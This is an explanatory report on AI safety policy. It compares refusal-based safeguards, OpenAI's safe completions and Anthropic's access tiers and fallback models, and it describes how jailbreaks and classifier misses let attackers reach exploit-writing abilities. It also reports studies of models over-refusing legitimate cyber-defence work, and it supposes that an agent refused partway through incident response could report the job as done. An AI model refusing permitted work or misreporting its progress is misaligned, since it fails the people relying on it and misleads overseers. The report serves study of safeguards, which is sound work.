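# Capability-level access control for AI models compared with allow-or-refuse safety policies

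## How AI models decide what to answer, and where access can be limited

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer large language models, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, to almost anyone who opens an account. Some of these models' abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or giving expert advice on viruses, are dangerous if misused. Providers have mostly handled this risk with an allow-or-refuse policy, under which a model either answers a request or declines it, the same way for every user. Since 2025, researchers and providers have proposed and partly built capability-level access control, which restricts particular abilities of a model, leaves the rest available, and can open the restricted ones to some users.

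The two approaches already overlap in commercial products. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

### Dual-use requests

A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve legitimate or harmful ends, depending on who asks and why. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The same question, in the same words, could come from a vaccine developer or from someone who hopes to alter a virus so that existing immunity no longer stops it. The developer needs the answer because a vaccine works by showing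 the immune system something it can learn to recognise.

A provider that looks only at those words can therefore decline a legitimate request (an over-refusal) or answer a harmful one (an under-refusal). Asking users to explain themselves is of limited help because, as Wybitul points out, an attacker can make up the context. An attacker could, for example, falsely claim to work in a vaccine laboratory.

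Providers also cannot solve the problem by carefully listing dangerous topics. In biology, dangerous organisms and substances are often the raw material for medicines. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. The same difficulty is even clearer in cybersecurity, where repairing a program and attacking it both start with a search for its weaknesses.

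Whether an answer is safe depends on its level of detail as well as its topic. A general explanation of how a class of attack works may be harmless, while tested instructions for carrying one out would not be, so a single request can have both safe and unsafe answers.

### The two layers of an allow-or-refuse policy

The first safeguard is in the model's training. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, its developer trains it further on how to respond to users, which includes teaching it to decline certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally did this for the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI treated each request as either safe or unsafe, based on the intent its wording implied, and trained the models to comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones.

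Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, think this fits dual-use requests badly. They put two versions of a question about igniting pyrotechnic material to o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way. Both versions asked for the same information. The model answered the more neutrally worded one in full and flatly refused the other. A policy writer who has only the two verdicts to work with can forbid a whole subject, virology for instance, or can permit it and accept that some answers will be dangerous. (OpenAI's own remedy is the safe completion, an answer that gives as much help as the safety policy allows and leaves out the dangerous detail.)

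Many providers add a classifier to the trained model, a separate system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds one. Its researchers write a list of rules, called a constitution, that describes permitted and restricted content in plain language. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generates many sample requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers train the classifier on them.

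In the system Sharma and colleagues describe, one classifier checks the incoming request and another checks the answer while the model is still producing it. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a fixed threshold, the system stops the answer.

The threshold determines which of the two errors a provider will see more of. Suppose the system blocks a request whenever the classifier's score *s* is greater than a threshold *t*. The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that score above *t*, and the under-refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that score at or below it. Lowering *t* blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both errors together, the provider needs a classifier that better separates the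 scores of harmful and legitimate requests.

Harmful requests are also rare, so even an accurate classifier can block many more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and a classifier catches 95 of those while blocking one legitimate request in a thousand. It would block about 1,000 legitimate requests to stop the 95 harmful ones.

Providers tend to set a limit on over-refusals and then block as many attacks as they can within it. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one that stopped the most attacks while keeping the share of ordinary conversations it blocked under a set limit. Their early prototype, tuned for caution, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, with better training data, recalibrated thresholds and a narrower scope, limited to chemical weapons, added 0.38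 percentage points to the refusal rate.

A request that crosses the threshold can also be sent for a closer check instead of being refused immediately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a classifier that needs little compute to screen all traffic and pass whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate one. In one version, the first classifier passed on roughly a tenth of traffic. Only the second classifier can block a request, so the first one's threshold can be very low. The final version of the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

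A provider may also set its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and describes its use in the company's cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and accepted that users would find this frustrating.

None of this tuning helps with the question about viral surface proteins. Two people who send the same words in the same setting get the same score, so any threshold lets both through or stops both. A better classifier reduces errors only when the text contains some evidence of whether the request is legitimate or harmful. When it doesn't, the provider has to learn something about the person, or accept either answering harmful requests or refusing legitimate ones.

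### Access control in computer security

Computer security has dealt with a version of this problem for more than half a century. One definition of *access control* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is the decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects. The subject is a user or a program acting for a user, and an object is a resource such as a file, a record or a device. A permission specifies what the subject may do with the object, such as read a file without changing it.

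*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the classic statement of the principles, uses an airline as an example. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight. Both use the same system but have different permissions, and the airline may have good reason to keep the list from reservation agents.

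Saltzer and Schroeder contrast this kind of controlled sharing with all-or-nothing systems, where users either have no access to a piece of information or share it equally. Three of the eight design principles they recommend apply directly to AI models.

Least privilege means that every user and program should have only the permissions needed for the current task. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents or abuse.

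Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should start from no access and define the conditions for granting it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains. When the mechanism is instead designed to exclude people, a fault tends to admit someone it should not, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

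Complete mediation requires checking every access, which requires a reliable way to identify where each request comes from. Identifying the source reliably is rather hard for a service with millions of customers.

An allow-or-refuse policy goes against the advice to deny access by default. The model answers unless something in the request triggers a refusal, so a failure to refuse can go unnoticed. Denying by default would be impractical for a general-purpose assistant, because someone would have to authorise even harmless subjects such as cooking before it could answer questions about them. Proposals for access control therefore allow answers on most subjects by default and deny them by default only in named categories, as Wybitul's framework does for sensitive parts of biology.

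The analogy with files is imperfect because a model's abilities don't have clear boundaries. A file is a distinct, named object, and a computer can tell with certainty whether a user has opened it. An ability such as exploit development overlaps with ordinary debugging and draws on much of the same knowledge. Before a provider can grant or withhold an ability, it has to decide where the ability begins and build a way to detect when a user is drawing on it.

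### The four places where a provider can set a limit

A provider can apply access control to the whole model, the user's account, the individual request, or the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that hold a model's knowledge and abilities. These options differ in how much sits behind a single lock. Everything behind the same lock gets the same level of protection, which Saltzer and Schroeder compare to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of the stones.

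A provider can limit access to the whole model by releasing it only to selected organisations. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, under its Project Glasswing programme. This method is simple and leaves outsiders with no model to experiment on, but it is also the coarsest limit possible. A hospital outside the group could not use the model to summarise records, even though that use raises no concern.

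**The user's account.** The provider sorts its users into access tiers. These are levels of permission, granted after verification, that determine which safeguards apply. Mythos 5 works this way, and so does the biology programme that Anthropic announced alongside it, which was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) objects that tiered access is coarse because a user gets either everything a model can do or a model that is weaker across the board. This overstates the problem for Anthropic's programmes, which open one field at a time, but access within each field is still coarse. A verified virologist can ask for things in the field that have no bearing on their work, and so can anyone who gets hold of their password.

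Providers can also use account-level control to take access away. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest restricting users who often trigger the provider's monitoring.

Access can also be limited for **a single request**. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5. When one flags a request, the system normally passes it to a less capable model, a step called a fallback. Anthropic says users can turn off the automatic switch, in which case the conversation pauses and they can reword the message. In one respect this is the finest of the four limits, because a programmer can lose the stronger model for one message and have it back for the next. But the classifier works from text, so on its own it leaves the antibody question unresolved. The obvious fix is to combine it with account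 tiers, so that the classifier establishes what the request is about and the account record shows whether the user has permission for that.

**The weights.** Training a model to refuse or putting a classifier in front of it leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, which is why jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, are possible. A provider could instead remove the knowledge. Shah and colleagues regard complete removal as ideal but say it has remained technically elusive and might harm beneficial uses too much. Roland and colleagues propose training a model so that its knowledge of a field such as virology collects in a separate module, which the provider can delete for most users and keep for a few. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to its production models.

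A limit in the weights can target one field while largely preserving general performance. However, everything the developer labelled as virology before training must be made available or unavailable together, including both textbook and alarming material. The limit is also slower to change than a classifier, which a provider can retrain in weeks, because changing what a module covers may mean training the model again.

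All of this assumes that the provider runs the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the user controls the machine and can leave out the account checks and the classifiers. Only a limit built into the weights might still work after they are published.

An attacker whose request is blocked learns at least that the request touched a restricted subject. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s New AI Permission System with Fable 5* (2026) argues that attackers often take a refusal as a sign of something valuable behind it. If so, refusals help show attackers where to keep probing.

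The positions differ on three questions. The first is how much refusals reveal, and whether any alternative reveals less. The second is whether a provider can restrict a dangerous ability narrowly enough to leave legitimate work unaffected. The third is whether providers can verify who should have the restricted ability without letting attackers in or shutting out people who have good reason to use it.

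## The case for one refusal policy for all users

An allow-or-refuse policy ignores who is asking. This has some advantages, most of which a provider loses once it starts sorting its users.

One argument for a single policy is that it treats users equally. A student at an obscure university, a hobbyist or a researcher between jobs gets the same help as an employee of a large company, and none of them has to persuade the provider that they deserve it. The provider also doesn't need passports or letters from employers, so it holds no file linking a named person to their questions about viruses or malware.

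A single policy also makes stolen accounts less dangerous. A thief who takes over a virologist's account can't learn anything about viruses from the model that a new account wouldn't have provided. If some accounts have extra permissions, people have more reason to steal them or obtain them by fraud.

A single policy is easier to test, too. If a provider can switch safeguards on and off separately for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, it has 2³ = 8 combinations to check, and a good result for one combination doesn't guarantee a good result for the others. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, had to assess one OpenAI model with all its safeguards on, with only the biology classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards. Outsiders can also check a single policy from an ordinary account. If a user thinks a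 refusal is unreasonable, they can publish the request for other people to try.

Perhaps the best argument concerns what users say about themselves. Anyone can type "I'm a security researcher". By the ordinary rules of probability, the claim should change the provider's opinion only if honest users and attackers make it at different rates:

odds of harmful purpose after the claim = odds before × (share of attackers who make the claim ÷ share of legitimate users who make it)

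If a fifth of each group makes the claim, the fraction equals one and the provider learns nothing from it. If the claim helped people get answers, attackers would make it more often, which would raise the fraction until the claim stopped helping. A policy that ignores unverified claims avoids this problem.

Under a single refusal policy, legitimate users also get no answer whenever the provider decides that a request is too dangerous. OpenAI's safe completions, the main amendment to this position, are meant to reduce that problem without requiring the provider to find out who the user is.

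### How safe completions work

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method is based mainly on whether the model's answer would be dangerous, and less on the intent a request implies.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. Under the old rules, the model refused requests that looked too much like they were seeking advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The new test, which Yuan and colleagues call "meaningful facilitation", is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Procedures and troubleshooting are more likely to do so than general information. The model can therefore answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of commonly known techniques.

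Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse, even if the information they request is general enough that the policy would otherwise allow it.

In the first of two training stages, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant policy, and tells it to consult the policy before it answers. The model chooses between answering directly, giving a safe completion, and refusing with a brief reason and alternatives. Another model filters out examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but leaves out the policy text so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them.

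The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the training strengthens whatever scores well. Two scoring models each give an answer a number between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Full instructions for something seriously dangerous have *s* = 0, so they earn nothing however helpful they are. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but has a low *h*, so it earns little. Yuan and colleagues point out that refusing everything is an easy way to be safe, and without the helpfulness score the model could do well that way.

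A model can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining why it won't and suggesting a safer route to the same goal. Suppose a bare refusal and a general explanation both score *s* = 1, but the refusal scores *h* = 0.1 and the explanation scores *h* = 0.6. The rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the explanation.

However, the formula can still score a more helpful answer above a safer one. An answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.7 earns 0.7, which is more than the perfectly safe explanation earns. OpenAI reserves intermediate safety scores for borderline, low-severity violations, so the reward shouldn't favour severe violations, but it can still favour minor ones.

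GPT-5 used this method on the pyrotechnics question, which o3 had answered in full. It declined to give the electrical values, but pointed to the fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet and offered a circuit template without numbers. A professional preparing a display could use that response, but would still have to look up the values elsewhere.

### GPT-5 compared with refusal-trained models

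Yuan and colleagues trained two experimental models that differed only in their safety training and compared them. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, with o3. All four models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times. A reasoning model then sorted the prompts by apparent intent, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

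The table gives the change from refusal training to safe completions.

| Prompts | Safety, matched pair | Helpfulness, matched pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Substantially higher |

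The matched pair is better evidence about safe completions than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3. GPT-5 is also newer and more capable than o3, which may account for some of its 9- and 10-point gains. The matched pair shows a safety gain only on dual-use prompts, where the method was supposed to help. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

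The largest gain in helpfulness came on malicious prompts because of the rating scale. A flat refusal gets 1, safety information gets 2, and a partial answer or a useful alternative gets 3. A model that explains its refusal and suggests something lawful will therefore score higher than one that just apologises.

Another weakness of the helpfulness figures is that they cover only safe answers. When a refusal-trained model answers a dual-use prompt in full and the grader marks the answer unsafe, the average excludes that very helpful answer but includes the model's refusals. This could make refusal training look less helpful than it was.

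The method also seems to make failures less serious. Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test with 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones that only looked risky. Among the answers the grader marked unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, safety on these prompts was about equal and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point.

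### How people receive partial answers

OpenAI also had outside reviewers compare pairs of answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't know which model had written which answer, and they judged safety for themselves because OpenAI didn't show them its policy.

In the matched pair, reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They found GPT-5 more helpful than o3 in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. Reviewers rated 90% of answers from both safe-completion models as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model in the matched pair and 85% for o3. They also preferred the safe-completion models when told to weigh helpfulness and safety together.

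These reviewers were reading other people's requests, though, and didn't need the answers themselves. Their ratings are good evidence that onlookers prefer a partial answer to a refusal, but someone who needs the information left out of a partial answer might find it just as frustrating as a refusal.

Some of the benefit may come from the explanation rather than the partial answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method in which the model still refuses the same requests but adds reasons and constructive alternatives to its refusals.

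Partial help can also be dangerous. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biology classifiers off, sometimes redirected high-risk requests but still gave help that could transfer to harmful uses. OpenAI's updated version refused every request in the same test.

### How OpenAI uses the method now

Safe completions are still part of OpenAI's safety work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with what was then the company's most capable public model, uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure of how the model handles difficult requests. Despite its name, the rate measures whether the model's responses and actions stay within the safety policy, so a flat refusal can count as a success.

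OpenAI therefore tests for over-refusal separately. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did, and helps more with legitimate ones. For agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, the tests cover the model's actions and not just its final message. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps the same sections on safe completions.

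OpenAI still relies heavily on refusals in cybersecurity. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals backed by classifiers and later detection of abuse. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for people doing defensive work. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests again with GPT-6.2 in November, after jailbreak resistance fell.

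OpenAI no longer has one policy for all users, either. Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk, and it applies stricter limits on some subjects to users who are, or seem to be, under 18. Some defenders can get more of its cyber abilities through an access programme. OpenAI still judges the content of the answer, as the one-policy position recommends, but what it allows depends partly on the account.

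### Refusals to cyber defenders

People who protect computer networks have to discuss attacks to stop them, so they are especially likely to run into over-refusal. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They treat all of these conversations as legitimate because the defenders were taking part in a sanctioned contest.

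The study covered three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%, and the overall rate was 12.2%. The rate also depended heavily on the task:

| Defensive task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
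| Log analysis | 0% |

Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for prompts without them. Surprisingly, prompts containing a sign that the user had permission, such as a mention of the defending "blue team", were refused more often than prompts without one (21.8% compared with 11.6%).

Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that attackers often invent authorisation in jailbreak attempts. If the second explanation is right, the model has a reason to distrust the claim. Even so, adding the claim seems to have made these models more likely to refuse, whereas it would make no difference under a policy that judged requests by content alone.

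However, the gap between 21.8% and 11.6% is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the claims to prompts at random. A student asking for help with something that sounds like an attack has more reason to mention the competition than one asking how to read a log file. Riskier requests would then contain more claims, and the models might have refused those requests anyway.

The labels are also rough. The researchers identified authorisation by searching for words and phrases, including "defender", which is also part of the name of Microsoft's antivirus software. They counted any answer containing a phrase such as "potentially malicious" as a refusal. A useful answer about malware could easily include those words, so the high refusal rate for malware analysis may be partly an artefact. When three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the automatic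 method found refusals in 50%. They therefore treat their published rates as upper bounds.

Another part of the study suggests that claims of authorisation were not the main cause of refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused, and scored them on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only the attack words and authorisation signals scored 0.572, while those that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models were apparently reacting to how close a request was in meaning to something harmful, which is hard for a defender to avoid.

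To test whether the authorisation claims contributed to refusals, the researchers had a language model rewrite refused prompts to remove the claim but keep the technical request the same. The refusal rate on this set of tasks fell by a little over a third, from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the correlation because it compares each request with a version of itself, so differences in how risky the tasks were can't explain the drop.

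It doesn't settle the matter, though, because language models can respond differently to the same prompt. The researchers rewrote only prompts that had already been refused, and they don't report resending those prompts unchanged. Some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt. Rewriting can also change more than the claim. In the one example the paper prints, the new version gives a different purpose for the request and still mentions a cybersecurity challenge. A better-controlled experiment would send every prompt many times, with and without the claim, including the prompts that the models had answered.

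The exact rates are probably a poor guide to models released in late 2026, but the underlying problem seems to persist. OpenAI was still warning in September that its safeguards could interrupt defensive work. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can switch to models without safeguards, while defenders in large organisations often can't. They also worry about automated defenders. A person can reword a refused question, but an agent refused partway through responding to an intrusion might fail, and could leave the system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

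### When two people send the same words

Safe completions give the provider more possible answers to choose from, but it still has to choose the same one for everyone who sends the same words in the same setting. Suppose that a share *p* of the people who ask a particular question mean harm. If an answer *a* is worth *B*(*a*) to each legitimate user and allows each attacker to do harm *H*(*a*), then its average value per person is

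(1 − *p*) × *B*(*a*) − *p* × *H*(*a*)

In an invented example, a thousand people ask the question, and one of them is an attacker. A full answer is worth 1 to each of the 999 others but lets the attacker do 2,000 worth of harm, for a total of −1,001. Refusing everyone gives 0. A partial answer that is worth 0.4 to each legitimate user and allows only 100 of harm gives about 300, so it is the best single policy. But a provider that could identify the attacker would give everyone else the full answer, for a total of 999.

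A single policy loses little when legitimate users mostly want an explanation and attackers mostly need a procedure. A car owner worried about theft, for example, can do quite well with an overview. But in the antibody example, the vaccine developer and the attacker want the same detail, so a partial answer either fails the developer or helps the attacker.

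## The case for sending only high-risk requests to a weaker model

A provider can fall back to a weaker model for a risky request instead of refusing it or leaving out part of the answer. Anthropic has run its strongest public models this way since June 2026.

### Restricting the whole model

Anthropic began in April 2026 by restricting a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, to members of Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and that roughly 40 more organisations responsible for critical software also had access.

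Anthropic said the model had uncovered thousands of serious flaws by then, and that all the major operating systems and browsers were affected. The company expected other models to reach this level soon, possibly in the hands of people who would not use them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. This is good evidence that defenders could use the model, although a weaker model might have found many of the same flaws.

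Even with 200 members, the programme excluded nearly everyone, but not for long. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

That public version was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two models have the same weights, so a user who gets past Fable 5's classifiers with a jailbreak can use all of Mythos 5's capabilities.

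Besides cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, Fable 5's new classifiers cover the development of frontier AI models and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. They vary in breadth. At launch, the biology classifiers caught most requests in the field, while those for AI development had a few narrow targets, such as the design of specialised chips. (For AI development, Anthropic at first limited the model covertly, but it dropped that approach within days, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).)

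Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, which cost the same as Fable 5 and less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose someone using the Claude app asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a browser flaw. One classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second, as in the system Cunningham and colleagues describe. The first classifier is a probe, which uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

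According to the system card for the two models, a report on their testing and safeguards (Anthropic, 2026), the second classifier is a separate language model, and the decision to block combines both classifiers' verdicts. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges, then added imitations of the jailbreaks it worried about most and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make widespread abuse possible.

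The classifiers check everything the model reads as well as what the user types. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that a file, a search result or something in the model's memory can trigger a block.

After the classifiers block the exploit request, the app reruns it on Claude Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, which may cause another fallback if the flagged message is still in the conversation. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the user may still get a refusal.

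By default, the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software, blocks flagged requests and returns a refusal that identifies the category. Developers can write their own code to try another model or opt in to automatic fallback. Anthropic's launch announcement describes Opus 4.8 as answering flagged requests automatically, which is more accurate for the apps than for the API. A developer who hasn't set up fallback effectively has an allow-or-refuse policy in the restricted areas.

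In one area nobody gets a fallback. If a request tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning, the system blocks it outright.

Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests, but the company may be able to find it later in the stored data. This gives business customers less privacy, although Anthropic says it won't train models on the data and will log every time an employee looks at it.

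### Why Anthropic prefers fallback to refusal

Anthropic argues that because Opus 4.8 is very capable, an answer from it is much better for the user than a refusal from Fable 5. It also says most people will rarely notice the restriction. In its early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

Suppose the classifiers flag a share *q* of a legitimate user's requests. If an answer from the strong model is worth *M* and one from the weaker model is worth *W*, the average value of a request is:

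| Policy | Average value | With *q* = 0.05, *M* = 1, *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, with fallback | (1 − *q*) × *M* + *q* × *W* | 0.985 |
| Strong model, with refusal | (1 − *q*) × *M* | 0.95 |
| Weaker model for everything | *W* | 0.7 |

The values of *M* and *W* are invented, but fallback comes out ahead whenever the weaker model's answers are worth something and the strong model's are worth more. Its advantage over refusal is small here because the classifiers flag so few requests. Its advantage over using the weaker model for everything is much larger. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz thinks this second comparison is the one that matters. He argues that Anthropic was never going to give the public an unrestricted Mythos 5, so users who dislike being sent to Opus 5% of the time should compare that with using Opus all the time.

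The weak point in this argument is that *q* varies widely between users. An average over all sessions includes many people who never ask about a restricted subject. For a virologist, *q* could be close to 1, and Fable 5 would be little more than an inconvenient way to reach Opus. Anthropic doesn't recommend its Fable models for professional biology research. Counting sessions also understates the disruption, because a day-long programming task with a dozen fallbacks counts the same as a short chat with one.

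Fallback also makes the model harder for outsiders to evaluate. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because some of their prompts were refused or sent to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%, so a tester who didn't check the labels would have published Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's.

### What an attacker loses

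Falling back to a second model restricts an attacker only if that model is worse at the dangerous task, such as writing exploits. Anthropic measured the difference in ability by running both models on the same tests, with Mythos 5's safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: average score out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
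| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model gained some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model caused at least a crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is widest in the Firefox test. Anthropic gave each model a set of crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, and asked it to turn one into an exploit that could read a secret file. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 of 250, though it often got part of the way.

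At those rates, an attacker would need about 1.1 attempts on average to get a working exploit from Mythos 5 and about 11 from Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, 24 attempts with Opus 4.8 would give about the same chance of success as one with Mythos 5. An attacker who can check automatically whether an exploit works might be willing to pay for 24 attempts, so for a target like this, fallback mostly adds to the attacker's time and expenses. On harder targets, where the weaker model never succeeds, repetition wouldn't help.

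The test also left out the browser's sandbox and other defences that a real attacker would have to defeat, so its success rates are much better evidence about the difference between the models than about the danger to Firefox users.

ExploitBench is harder to pass by luck. It uses 41 recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and divides the path from a crash to full control into 16 steps that a program can check. Mythos 5 reached full control on more than half of the flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 steps, fewer than Opus 4.8 did. In June, therefore, an attacker couldn't easily make up the difference by switching to OpenAI.

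The gap between the two models is much smaller for finding vulnerabilities than for exploiting them. On CyberGym, they are less than six percentage points apart. Sending requests for help finding vulnerabilities to Opus 4.8 therefore takes little away from attackers, but it still interrupts defenders.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on 410 ExploitBench attempts. They flagged 407, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the strong model can do a little work before the switch. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no real advantage over Opus 4.8, which was already public, although nobody in this test was trying to avoid detection.

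A determined attacker will try. If *m* is the share of exploit requests that the classifiers miss, and *M* and *W* are now the two models' success rates, the attacker's overall success rate is

*W* + *m* × (*M* − *W*)

With the Firefox figures, the result is 12.8% when *m* = 5% and 8.8% when the classifiers miss nothing. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak would push *m* close to 100% and get almost everything Mythos 5 can do. A wide gap between the models therefore makes fallback a stronger restriction but also makes a jailbreak more valuable.

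The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic an indication of what such a jailbreak could expose. It judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside. Mythos 5 completed one simulated attack in full in six of ten attempts. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the finding doesn't extend to well-run companies that notice intruders.

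### Tests of the safeguards before release

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all dangerous cyber tasks at once, while a task-specific jailbreak unblocks only one. The company expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though not to be perfect, and planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak.

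Most of the testers worked on a set of offensive tasks that older Claude models could usually complete. This was sensible because when a tester failed, the cause was probably the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. However, completing one of these tasks doesn't show that the tester had reached the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

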